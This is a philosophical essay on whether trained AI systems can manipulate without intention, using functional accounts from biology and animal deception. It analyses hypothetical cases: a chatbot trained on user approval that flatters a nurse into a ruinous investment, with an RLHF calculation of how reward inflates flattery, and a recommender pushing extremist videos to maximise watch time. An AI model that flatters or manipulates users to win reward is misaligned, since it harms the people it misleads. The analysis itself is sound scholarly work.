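# Manipulation by function: whether training can make an AI system manipulative without any intention

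## What is a function, and why would manipulation need one?

Manipulation is a kind of influence that is neither honest persuasion nor coercion. Examples include flattery, guilt trips, nagging and playing on someone's fears. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common, but most explain manipulation in terms of a manipulator who wants something from another person and tries to get it in an objectionable way. AI systems are a hard case for these accounts because they influence many people but may not want anything. One proposal is to replace the manipulator's intention with a *function*, in roughly the sense that the function of the heart is to pump blood.

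Suppose a company trains its chatbot on user approval, making replies that get a thumbs-up more likely and replies that get a thumbs-down less likely. The engineers want the chatbot to be helpful, and they treat approval as a reasonable sign that a reply helped. After some months, the chatbot starts flattering users. A nurse writes that she is thinking of putting her savings into a friend's restaurant but worries about the lease. The chatbot praises her head for business, attributes her worry to fear of success, and ignores the lease, which is ruinous, and she signs. Nobody at the company planned this, and the model may have no intentions of any kind. But if the friend had written the same reply to get her money, most people would readily call it manipulation.

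### The standard view

According to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an essay for general readers, most philosophers who work on manipulation accept something like a two-part condition. The manipulator must intend, consciously or not, to get the target to do something, and must show too little concern for the target as an agent, someone who makes up their own mind based on reasons.

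The philosopher Marcia Baron holds a version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), she describes the manipulator's state of mind as intent combined with recklessness, meaning that he aims to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about the means. This does not require a plan to deceive. A salesman who wants a signature, and does not care whether he gets it by informing the customer or by frightening her, meets both conditions. Baron adds that a manipulator need not be aware of his intention.

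Kate Manne, another philosopher, goes further in separating manipulation from awareness. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her less attention than she thinks they should, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, but Manne still finds it plausible to call the giving manipulative. She even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. A critic can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but strictly requiring conscious intention has awkward results in other cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that small children seem to manipulate their parents before they are capable of the complicated intentions that some theories require.

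Manne's example of Joan is only of limited help in understanding the chatbot. Joan is a person with wishes and grievances, and she has a motive even though she is unaware of it. The example explains her behavior by pointing to a less conscious part of her mind, but it is unclear whether the chatbot has a mind at all.

*Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (Cardiff University, 2024) gives the usual reason for including intention in the definition of manipulation, which is that intentions separate purposeful influence from accidental outcomes. Suppose a pharmacist has toothache, and her grim face frightens a customer into buying the more expensive medicine. The customer has reasoned badly because of her, but she has not manipulated him. Intention also explains why a failed attempt can be manipulative. A swindler's sales pitch is still manipulative if his victim sees through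 it. Any replacement for intention has to exclude cases like the pharmacist's and still count the failed swindle as manipulative.

Some people think manipulation requires intention, but locate that intention in the people behind the machine, so that "the algorithm manipulates us" really means "the company manipulates us". This is often true, but not when a learning system does something its makers neither wanted nor foresaw, as in the nurse's case. The engineers may have been careless, but they released the chatbot's honest replies with the same carelessness as its flattering ones, so their state of mind cannot be what distinguishes the two.

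Others stop using the word "manipulation" for such cases. Joris Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, that nobody can identify one in many cases where algorithms choose what people see online, and that the moral complaint therefore needs a different basis. Milder versions allow that a machine manipulates "in a looser sense", or that its influence merely resembles manipulation. These positions are consistent, and anyone attached to the standard view should probably hold one of them. Their drawback is that they classify the friend's letter and the chatbot's identical reply differently, no matter how similar the damage and the way it came about. Definitions that drop the intention avoid this problem, but they need another way to exclude the pharmacist.

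### The heart, which pumps and also thumps

The heart is a well-studied biological example of purpose without intention. It pumps blood, makes a thumping noise, takes up room in the chest and adds to the body's weight, but only pumping is its function. Usefulness alone does not explain the difference. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) cites an observation by the philosophers Frankfurt and Poole that heart sounds also contribute to health, because doctors use them to diagnose disease, yet nobody thinks the heart's function is to make noise.

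The modern debate starts with Larry Wright's article "Functions" of 1973, which, in the judgement of Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively changed its direction. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two things hold:

- (a) X is there because it does Z;
- (b) Z happens as a result of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump, which satisfies (a), and the pumping results from their being there, which satisfies (b). The noise hearts make satisfies only (b), since it results from their being there but doesn't explain why they are there. The formula also fits a knife, whose blade is there because it cuts, but in that case the explanation involves a cutler who intended it to cut.

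It is less obvious what the "because" could mean for hearts. A particular heart began to pump only after it had formed, so its pumping cannot have caused it to form. Cummins argued that explaining the presence of hearts by what they do cites something causally irrelevant, like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. He allowed that a function can explain why a thing is there only if someone put it there deliberately, and even then the cause is the designer's belief about what the thing will do.

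The reply is that this heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped, so the cause still comes before its effect. Animals whose hearts pumped well lived longer and left more young, which inherited the genes that build such hearts.

Wright's formula also assigns functions to things that have none. Christopher Boorse, an early critic, imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Wright's two conditions therefore make releasing gas the leak's function, which is absurd. The leak doesn't descend from earlier leaks, and there was no competition in which leaks of its kind did better than others.

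Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander made that kind of past part of the definition of a function. Millikan introduced the term "proper function" in the 1980s. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier items and exists now because those items did that thing, thanks in part to the features copied. This definition isn't limited to genes and organs, and Millikan herself extended it to cultural items that spread by imitation.

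Karen Neander's 1991 paper *Functions as Selected Effects* defended a definition of function made for biology. On this definition, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes that build the organ. Inclusive fitness is an animal's success in passing on its genes, counting copies passed on by relatives it helped. The heart's function is to pump blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for circulating blood. The thumping noise is a *by-product*, because it has always accompanied the pumping but is not why hearts were selected. An effect that meets the definition is a *selected-effects function*, which philosophers also call an etiological function, from the Greek for "cause".

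Millikan and Neander differ over what such a definition is for. According to Amundson and Lauder's *Function without purpose*, Millikan offered a theoretical definition, while Neander analysed what biologists mean by the word. They can therefore answer a familiar objection in different ways. William Harvey worked out in the early seventeenth century that the heart circulates the blood. He wrote more than two hundred years before Darwin, so he cannot have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for doing so. Millikan can answer that Harvey identified a function without knowing what functions are, just as people identified water without knowing its chemistry. Neander can answer that she is analysing how present-day biologists use the word. Millikan's approach is easier to apply to software, because there is no settled expert usage there to analyse.

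### Failure, and purpose without a designer

A thing can have a selected-effects function and fail to perform it, because the function depends on the past. A heart in cardiac arrest pumps no blood, but pumping is still its function because the history that gave it that function has not changed. This is why we can say that the heart is malfunctioning, and not merely behaving differently. A thing can have a function even when most things of its kind fail to perform it. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs, although nearly all of them die without doing so.

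Cummins's own account starts instead from how scientists explain what a complex system can do, which is by breaking its capacity down into the simpler capacities of its parts. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do one job and the jobs are done in a certain order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities the explanation relies on. In general, a part's function is to do a certain thing, *relative to* an analysis of some capacity of the whole, if the part can do it and the analysis correctly explains the whole's capacity partly by appeal to this ability. It sounds right to say that the heart functions as a pump because everyone has the circulation in mind, but wrong to say that it functions as a noise-maker because no analysis in use relies on the noise.

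On Cummins's account, a thing's function does not depend on its history. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building, lodged upright in a mosaic, and has served the local people as a sundial for centuries. He says its function is to tell the time, even though that is not why it is there.

One problem with this account is that it requires a part to be *capable* of performing its function. Strictly, a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping, so it is hard to say what it is failing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) records two replies from Cummins's side. One is that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction, and the other is that an abnormal organ is simply a statistically unusual one. Sperm are a problem for the second reply, at least in its simplest form, because most of them never fertilize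 an egg.

Historical accounts have had to defend their own claim to explain malfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies argued that if an item is a heart only because it does what hearts were selected to do, then an item that cannot do it is not a heart, and so not a malfunctioning one. The natural answer is that an item belongs to a kind by descent, not performance. Ema Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, gives a more detailed historical answer, with two conditions for belonging to a functional kind that an item can meet even if it fails to do its job. Historical accounts seem able to meet the objection if they define carefully what makes an item a member of a kind.

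Biologists use the word in both ways, and for many purposes the two accounts need not compete. Cummins's account suits a physiologist who asks how the circulation works, while Millikan's or Neander's suits someone who asks why animals have hearts at all. (Other theories tie function to what a thing is now disposed to do, or only to its recent past.) For manipulation the choice matters more. Suppose the pharmacist's toothache is chronic and her grim expression regularly leads customers to buy the more expensive medicine. In an analysis of how the shop makes its money, her expression could well have a function of Cummins's kind. But it still isn't manipulation, because its effect on customers doesn't explain why it is there. She looks grim because her tooth hurts, and would look just as grim if it drove customers away.

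A selected-effects function therefore seems able to exclude accidents and include failures, as intention did in the standard view. An effect that played no part in bringing a behaviour about is not that behaviour's function, and a behaviour keeps its function even when it fails. A function of this kind also needs no designer, since hearts are for pumping even though nobody intended them to pump.

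The word "for" should not be read as implying more than this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers who use the notion of function treat its norms as descriptive. The fact that a heart's function is to pump does not, without some further premise, imply anything about what anyone ought to do. If the chatbot's flattery turned out to have the function of swaying people against their better judgement, that would be a fact about where the flattery came from, and it would not settle whether the flattery wronged the nurse.

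### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

Whether the flattery has a function of this kind depends on its history, which for a language model is mostly training. A language model is a neural network, a formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights therefore determine the probability of every complete reply y the model might give in a context x. These probabilities make up the model's *policy*, written π(y | x).

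Training changes the weights, usually in two stages. In *pre-training*, developers run the network over a vast collection of text. Wherever its prediction differs from the actual next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. A model trained this way can continue almost any kind of writing, including flattery, because people have written a lot of it.

The second stage turns this imitator of text into an assistant. A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developers train a second network to predict how much people will like a reply. Its prediction is a single number, the *reward* r(x, y). The chatbot then writes many replies, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that replies with a high reward become more probable.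 Usually there is also a penalty for moving too far from the earlier policy, so the algorithm is trying to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the earlier policy),

where β sets how heavily the distance counts. The company in the invented case uses its customers' thumbs directly as the reward, which is a variant of the same method.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the chatbot has only two possible replies to the nurse, and before this stage it gives the frank one 60% of the time and the flattering one 40%. Users approve of the frank reply half the time and the flattering reply 80% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. With the standard measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e raised to the power (0.8 − 0.5)/β. If β is 0.1, that factor is about 20. The odds of flattery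 rise from 2:3 to about 13:1, so the chatbot now flatters 93% of the time, although the engineers have written no rule about flattery.

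## How can animals manipulate without intentions?

Animals influence one another in ways that look manipulative, though most of them probably have no intentions about what another animal will believe. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs explained this influence without relying on such intentions. They argued that animal signals evolve because they get other animals to act in ways that benefit the sender, sometimes at the other animals' expense, and they called this manipulation. The term refers to why the signal exists, and *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* (Stegmann, 2013) points out that it implies no malice or planning.

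Dawkins and Krebs were reacting to the older idea that signals evolve to convey information. Suppose every animal in a population honestly displays how ready it is to fight. A cheat that exaggerates its readiness will win disputes without fighting, so its genes spread. Receivers then evolve to ignore the display, and animals no longer benefit from producing it. It is hard to see how natural selection could maintain a signal whose function was to inform, so Dawkins and Krebs concluded that signals never had that function.

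### Why receivers go on responding

The same reasoning counts against the manipulation view. If responding to a signal harms receivers, selection favours those that respond less, until the signal gains the sender nothing and disappears. But signals are widespread, and according to Stegmann, most researchers now think that they are reliable on average and could not have evolved otherwise. Researchers have identified several mechanisms that keep signals reliable, such as displays so demanding that only an animal with the advertised quality can sustain them. Defenders of the manipulation view reply that harmful signals need not disappear, because resisting a signal has its own disadvantages and senders keep evolving too.

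Krebs and Dawkins revised their view in 1984 to give the receiver a larger part. They described communication as a contest between manipulation and what they called mind-reading, which means using regularities in another animal's behaviour to predict what it will do next. An animal that backs away from bared teeth because they have usually come before a bite is mind-reading, even if it has no idea that other animals have minds. Mind-reading protects the receiver but also leaves it open to manipulation, because its alertness to the other animal gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system" (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984, *Animal signals*).

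The blog post *Defining Deception* makes the same point with a simple case, the anglerfish. Small fish bite at small wriggling things because, over their evolutionary history, such things were usually food. The anglerfish's lure is a small piece of flesh that wriggles. If small fish had never learned or evolved to treat wriggling as evidence of food, the lure would catch nothing.

In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble summarises Krebs and Dawkins's prediction that conflicting interests should produce an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers, with ever more costly signals, while shared interests should produce cheap "conspiratorial whispers". Noble's own models suggest that signalling evolves only if it benefits both parties.

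That result is about averages, and it leaves room for some manipulation. Suppose a share p of the signals an animal receives are honest. Responding to an honest one gains it b, and responding to a dishonest one costs it c. Responding pays on average as long as

p × b > (1 − p) × c.

If four signals in five are honest, the receiver should keep responding unless one deception harms it more than four honest signals help it. Manipulative signals can therefore last for a long time if they are rare enough or do the receiver little enough harm.

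### Signals, cues and honest influence

John Maynard Smith and David Harper gave a widely used definition of a signal in 2003. On their definition, which Stegmann quotes, a signal is an act or structure that

- changes the behaviour of other organisms,
- evolved because of that effect, and
- works because the receiver's response has evolved too.

The second requirement is Wright's "X is there because it does Z", where the "because" refers to natural selection. The third excludes brute force, such as a stag shoving a rival aside, because a shove would work just as well on an inanimate object.

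Biologists contrast signals with *cues*, which are features that other animals learn something from but that did not evolve for that purpose. A rattlesnake's rattle can be both. The rattling probably evolved to warn off other animals, so it is a signal. But a warm snake rattles faster than a cold one, and California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear fast rattling, since warm snakes are more agile and dangerous. The speed of the rattle is a cue, because it did not evolve to tell squirrels the snake's temperature. The pharmacist's grim face is also a cue for her customers.

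This lets biologists separate influence from accident without mentioning intentions, but it does not yet separate manipulation from honest influence. Red deer stags roar at each other before they fight, and strong stags roar more often. In one of Stegmann's examples, a challenger initially thinks a rival is equally likely to be weak or strong. If strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones only 5% of the time, then after hearing frequent roaring he should lower the chance that the rival is weak to about 6%. The challenger leaves, and the roarer keeps his females. Roaring presumably evolved because it has this effect on rivals, so it is manipulation by the standard of 1978, although in ordinary English it is closer to fair warning.

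A notion of manipulation closer to the ordinary one has to specify *how* the signal works. One possibility is that it misleads. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls that scare meerkats away from their food, then takes the food. But some signals seem to exploit a receiver's responses without misinforming it. Male *Engystomops* frogs court females with a call known as a whine, and in some species they sometimes add a short sound known as a chuck, which makes the call more attractive to females. When researchers played recordings with added chucks to females of a species whose males never produce them, those females also preferred the calls with chucks. The most likely explanation is that the preference came first and some males evolved a sound that exploits it, although later work has challenged parts of this history.

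If that is right, a chuck need not give the female any false information, and she need not lose anything by preferring it. Proponents of the manipulation view still call it manipulation. *Redefining animal signaling* (2010), by Owren, Rendall and Ryan, belongs to this tradition, which describes signalling as influence on receivers and gives information little or no role. Humans also manipulate each other both with and without deception. A swindler gives his victim false beliefs, while a nag can wear someone down without saying anything untrue. Most of the precise work in biology and philosophy concerns deception, which is only part of what a theory of manipulation has to cover.

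### The firefly's flash

The standard example of deception is a firefly. Male fireflies flash as they fly, and a receptive female flashes back. The two keep exchanging flashes until the male finds her. Females of the genus *Photuris* can imitate the answering flash of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and they eat the *Photinus* males they lure this way.

Neither insect needs to intend anything for this to happen. *Photuris* females imitate the flash because doing so helped their ancestors catch food, and *Photinus* males approach it because such flashes usually led their ancestors to mates.

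The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way to measure how far a signal like this leads its receiver astray. The information a signal carries about a state of the world is

I = log₂( P(state given signal) / P(state) ).

The result is zero if the signal leaves the probability of the state unchanged, +1 bit if the signal doubles that probability, and −1 bit if the signal halves it. These probabilities are the chances of each state before the signal and given the signal, and they need not be the firefly's beliefs.

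Suppose a male is near an insect that is equally likely to be a mate or a predator, and the flash raises the probability of "mate" from 0.5 to 0.8. If the insect is a predator, the flash carries log₂(0.8/0.5) = +0.68 bits about the false state, "mate". The probability of "predator" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so the flash carries log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits about the true state.

Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls it deception if senders also use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. The firefly's flash and the drongo's alarm call both count as deception by this definition.

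### Deception as a function

The conditions about benefit and expense are there for a reason. Every definition of deception must satisfy what Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call the *error condition*, which is that it must not count mere mistakes as deception. Definitions for humans usually meet this condition by requiring an intention to mislead. Biologists cannot do that for fireflies, so most of them require that the sender gain, the receiver lose, or both. Artiga and Paternotte propose to use function. In their definition, a state M of an organism is deceptive if and only if

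1. M has the function of causing a misinformative state in another organism, or of keeping it from acquiring a particular piece of information; and
2. M does lead to a misinformative state.

They speak of a "state" because many deceptive traits are not signals. Some passion flowers have structures that look like the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies. The butterflies, whose larvae eat the plant, avoid places that seem to have eggs already. This avoidance evolved in response to real eggs, so the false eggs are not a signal by Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, but they are surely deceptive.

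"Function" in clause 1 means a selected-effects function, except that Artiga and Paternotte also let intentions give things functions. On their account, Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to. Some of Millikan's followers are stricter. They hold that only copies of earlier items have functions, so a single intention could not give a new sentence a function.

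Clause 2 is there because "deceive" is a success verb, which means that a trick that fools nobody is only attempted deception. A failed swindle is still manipulative, so a functional account of manipulation would probably need only a version of clause 1.

Clause 1 meets the error condition. If a tufted capuchin monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call, the call misinforms the other monkeys. But alarm calls exist in the population because of the times they accompanied real predators, so misinforming others is not this call's function. Subordinate capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and lets the subordinates reach more food. The sound may be the same in both cases, so the definition can separate them only if it assigns functions to something narrower than the sound, such as the habit of calling near contested food,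 and if that habit has its own history of success.

Whether an animal's behaviour counts as deception can depend on its history, even when the present facts are the same. Artiga and Paternotte consider a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. At first this is more like a collective error than deception, because the misuse has not spread through its effect on anyone.

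Meeting the error condition in this way lets them drop the requirements of benefit and harm, which they think exclude too much. One of their examples is Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie. Afterwards Yeroen limped, but only when Nikkie was around. If Nikkie saw the limp and held back from attacking him, that would be deception on their account, whether or not holding back harmed Nikkie.

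The requirement that the sender benefits is harder to drop, since it is difficult to see how a trait could spread without benefiting the animal that has it. Artiga and Paternotte start from human lies, which come in every combination of benefit and harm to liar and hearer. Some white lies help the hearer at the liar's expense, and some spiteful lies hurt both. They could find no cases in other animals where the sender doesn't benefit, so they invented some. In one, a group has no alarm call for a certain predator, so an animal warns the others with the call for a different one. The others flee in a way that is not ideal for this predator but is better than staying put, while the caller makes itself easier to find. Kin selection, which favours genes that help relatives carrying copies of them, could maintain this behaviour.

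Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, describes a possible real case in pied babblers, birds of southern Africa. Adults make a purring call when they feed their nestlings, which learn to associate it with food by about two weeks of age. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults make the same call when a predator is near and there is no food. The fledglings move towards the adult and away from the danger, and the calling has probably persisted because this benefits them. Birch thinks the call may be altruistic in the biological sense when the caller is not a parent, but nobody has shown that calling reduces the adult's lifetime reproductive success.

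Artiga and Paternotte accept that most deceivers gain and most of the deceived lose, and that biologists can sensibly look for gains and losses when searching for deception in the field. They deny only that gain or loss is part of what deception is. The babblers seem to support this view, because requiring harm would classify the purring call and the drongo's alarm call as different kinds of thing, although both work by getting an animal to respond to something that is not there.

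Another objection is that deceptive traits never have the time to spread through a population and acquire a function, because receivers keep evolving defences in an arms race. If a trick becomes too common, selection starts to work against it.

Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait can have a function without spreading to the whole population or lasting forever. Some male scorpionflies imitate females to get the insects that other males bring as courtship gifts, and then offer those insects to real females. Only some males do this, but the imitation is plainly an adaptation. Artiga and Paternotte also adopt Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, on which a trait's function depends on recent selection. This seems enough to answer the objection, since a trick that works only while it is uncommon still exists because it works.

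### What is a misinformative state?

Artiga and Paternotte did not define "misinformative", but suggested Skyrms's measure as one possible definition. Critics have focused on the lack of a settled definition.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that Skyrms's test is too easy to meet. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under the first of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probabilities of the three positions go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The probability that the ball is under the second cup has gone up, and the ball isn't there, so by Skyrms's test you have received misinformation. But you are closer to the truth than before, because you have ruled out the third cup.

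This is a problem for the firefly example. The earlier calculation assumed that an insect was certainly there and only its kind was in doubt, but usually it is also possible that no insect is there. Suppose that before the flash the probabilities are 0.08 for a mate, 0.02 for a predator and 0.90 for no insect. After the flash they are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. "Mate" and "predator" have each become ten times as likely (+3.32 bits), and the odds between them are still 4 to 1. The male has correctly learned from the flash that an insect is there, but he has learned nothing about which kind it is.

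Fallis and Lewis therefore concluded that the flash is not deceptive once the imitation is established and males' responses have adjusted to it, although it would have been misleading when *Photuris* first began to imitate it. They accepted this conclusion reluctantly. Birch thinks it counts heavily against their analysis, because biologists regard this kind of mimicry as a central case of deception. Fallis and Lewis later offered a new account of what a signal means, in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

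Birch objects that Artiga and Paternotte's definition is too permissive if it uses Skyrms's measure. Suppose a species has one alarm call for two predators, and the best response to both is to flee. The call raises the probability of each predator, including the one that is absent, and it could easily have the function of putting receivers into the resulting state. The functional definition would then count the call as deceptive, even though the caller is informing the others as well as it can with a single call. Reading "misinformative state" as "false belief" avoids this problem but excludes any animal too simple to have beliefs, which defeats the purpose of the definition.

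Birch proposes his own definition. A signal sent in some situation is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- It elicits a behaviour that receivers perform because the behaviour pays in a *different* situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it pays in this one.
- The sender uses the signal as part of a strategy, which is a pattern of behaviour that can pass down the generations.
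- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers behaving this way in the actual situation.

A *Photinus* male approaches the flash because approaching mates is beneficial, and approaching predators played no part in producing this behaviour. When monkeys have one alarm call for two predators, those that hear it flee because fleeing benefits them in both cases, so the call is not deceptive. Birch avoids the word "function" because philosophers disagree about what it means, but he says that if function depends on recent selection, his last condition amounts to requiring that the behaviour have a function. Birch disagrees with Artiga and Paternotte about what the effect on the receiver must be, but all three agree that it must help explain the sender's behaviour.

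In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) answer that a misinformative state is a *false representation*. They now treat deception as a kind of mimicry. A trait deceptively mimics a model if its function is to cause, by partially copying the model, the same representation in the receiver that the model would cause, but a false one. The *Photuris* flash copies a *Photinus* flash, and its function is to make a *Photinus* male represent a female of his own species where there is none.

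This handles the cases that were a problem for the earlier definition. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that tries either soon learns to avoid both. Seeing a monarch raises the probability that the butterfly is a viceroy, which Skyrms's measure counts as misinformation. But the pattern's function is not to make the bird represent anything falsely. At most, it hides which butterfly is there. Artiga and Paternotte now say that hiding the truth is not enough for deception, so they drop the second half of their old clause 1.

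Artiga and Paternotte's account requires the receiver to have representations, and applying it requires knowing what they represent. If the male firefly's response represents "mate or predator", the flash produces a true representation and the male is not deceived. Artiga and Paternotte leave this question to a theory of representation and mention several candidates, but that debate is far from settled. Withrington argues in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that the most influential theory of this type, on which a signal represents whatever must be the case for the receiver's response to be beneficial, gives implausible results when used alone. Birch's definition avoids the problem because it depends only on why the receiver responds, so it is probably the safer model when a signal's meaning is disputed.

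### From fireflies to people

This work shows that a concept of deception can exclude mistakes without requiring intentions, but not that the ordinary concept works that way. Birch treats biological deception as a technical term, which biologists may define however helps their research. He compares it with altruism. A diseased ant that leaves its colony to die alone is altruistic in the biological sense, because the behaviour harms the ant and has persisted by benefiting others. It does not follow that a person can be kind without caring about others. A philosopher who thinks manipulation requires an intention can likewise accept everything biologists say about fireflies and add that they use the word in a different sense.

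Artiga and Paternotte want a single account of human and animal deception, and Vladimir Krstić has since offered a functional analysis of human deception. One of their reasons is that biologists already use human cases as a guide when they decide which animals deceive. Another is that it can be very hard to tell whether a monkey or an ape intends to mislead. With a shared definition, we can say that Yeroen deceived Nikkie without settling whether he intended to. These are good reasons for having a broad category, but it can contain narrower ones, and our concept of human deception might be one that requires an intention.

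Their human examples don't help decide the question either, because the function in those examples comes from an intention. Clinton's denial counts as deception on both the functional and the traditional definitions because of the same intention. A better test would be a behaviour that persists among people because it misleads or pressures them, although nobody means it to. Joan's extravagant presents might be such a case, if she keeps giving them because her relatives feel guilty and give her attention. The chatbot's flattery might be another.

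## How can manipulation be defined by function instead of intention?

The simplest way to define manipulation without intention is to describe only what the influence does to the person influenced. Most of such a definition can be taken from the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideals that people try to live up to. For example, we try to believe what the evidence supports and to fear only what is dangerous. Noggle defines manipulative action as the *attempt* to make someone fall short of such ideals, so his definition still requires an intention.

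Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps the ideals but doesn't require an attempt to make someone fall short of them. In her view, manipulating someone means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in ways that are typically, or probably in this context, against her self-interest. Allen Wood, also writing in 2014, describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts people's rational decision-making and disrupts ways of choosing that they would endorse on clear reflection. Neither definition requires a manipulator with a plan, and Wood is willing to call advertising, and even capitalism, manipulative.

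The chatbot's flattery fits both definitions, but so do many things that don't manipulate anyone. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give two examples in their chapter "Manipulative Machines" (2022). In one, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud directly causes a belief that falls short of the ideal for beliefs, but it doesn't manipulate her.

The other example in the four philosophers' essay for Cardiff University is about Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his reasoning and is bad for him, but has not manipulated him.

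Restricting the definitions to influence by agents would exclude the mud but not the stranger, who is an agent. It would also make the chatbot's case depend on whether a chatbot is an agent, and the main reason for leaving intention out was to avoid questions like that.

### The explanatory condition

Pepp and colleagues keep the idea of bypassed reasoning and add a condition about causes. On their view, a feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if

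- it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
- its presence is "partly explained by its tendency to have this kind of influence", as they put it in the essay for Cardiff University.

The condition excludes the mud, because its potential to mislead Jane played no part in how it got there. It also excludes the stranger, who would look the same if Daniel had never been born, and the pharmacist with toothache.

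In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents that make her inattentive relatives feel guilty. The guilt plausibly moves them without giving them any better reason to visit her, which is the kind of influence manipulation requires. If she would be just as lavish with relatives who felt no guilt, she is only generous. But her giving meets the explanatory condition, and so is manipulative, if it continues partly because guilty relatives give her attention, whether through an unconscious wish or a habit their attention has reinforced. She may also enjoy choosing presents, because the condition requires only a partial explanation.

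The philosophers' main machine example is a hypothetical Instagram algorithm. An engineer builds it to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some viewers sympathise, and others are appalled but can't look away. The engineer foresaw none of this. But the algorithm shows these videos partly because they tend to keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to, so both conditions hold.

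### Prediction or history?

The condition does not specify how a tendency explains a behaviour. On a predictive reading, the system selects the behaviour because it predicts that the behaviour will have the influence. On a historical reading, the behaviour occurs because the same behaviour had the influence in the past and some process kept it as a result.

Two toy recommenders illustrate the difference. The first, a forecaster, estimates how long a user would watch each available video and shows the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates are nine minutes for a propaganda video and six for a cooking video, it shows the propaganda video.

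The other works by trial and error. Each type of video has a weight, and the weights start out equal. It picks a type at random, in proportion to the weights, and multiplies that type's weight by 1.01 for every minute the user watches. If people watch propaganda for nine minutes on average and cooking for six, then after a hundred showings of each they have watched 300 more minutes of propaganda. The weight for propaganda is then 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20, times the weight for cooking.

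The system still shows today's video because of how earlier showings affected viewers, even if such a weight could be called an implicit forecast. The forecaster doesn't need that history, because its engineers could fit its estimates to another company's data. It could then show propaganda to its first user.

Only the historical reading involves a claim about selected effects. The forecaster also has a history, because its engineers adjusted it until its estimates matched what people watched. But this process keeps estimates because they are accurate, not because of what they lead people to do. It would keep a correct estimate of two minutes as readily as a correct estimate of nine.

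Pepp and colleagues' machine examples mostly fit the predictive reading. They describe the Instagram algorithm too briefly to settle how it works, but if it shows users whatever it predicts will score best on watching time and clicks, it fits that reading. The example is then closer to the standard view than it first appears, because a prediction combined with a rule for acting on it looks like a very simple intention, and some defenders of the standard view might accept it as one.

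The *Photuris* firefly need not predict anything about the males it attracts, and the nurse's chatbot may be similar. Training made flattery more likely because users approved of it, and this could happen even if nothing in the model estimates how a particular user will react. The historical reading can cover such a case if training is the right kind of history.

A swindler who makes up a new story is the opposite case. He predicts that the story will fool his victim, but it has never worked before. The functional account therefore has to rely on his intention instead, as Artiga and Paternotte do with Clinton's denial.

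There is also a reason to tighten the explanatory condition. It closely resembles Wright's "X is there because it does Z", and it faces a counterexample similar to Boorse's gas leak. Suppose a hospital sign has slipped on its bracket and points the wrong way. The caretaker would straighten it if he noticed, but he trusts it like everyone else. The sign keeps pointing the wrong way partly because it misleads him, but it doesn't manipulate anyone.

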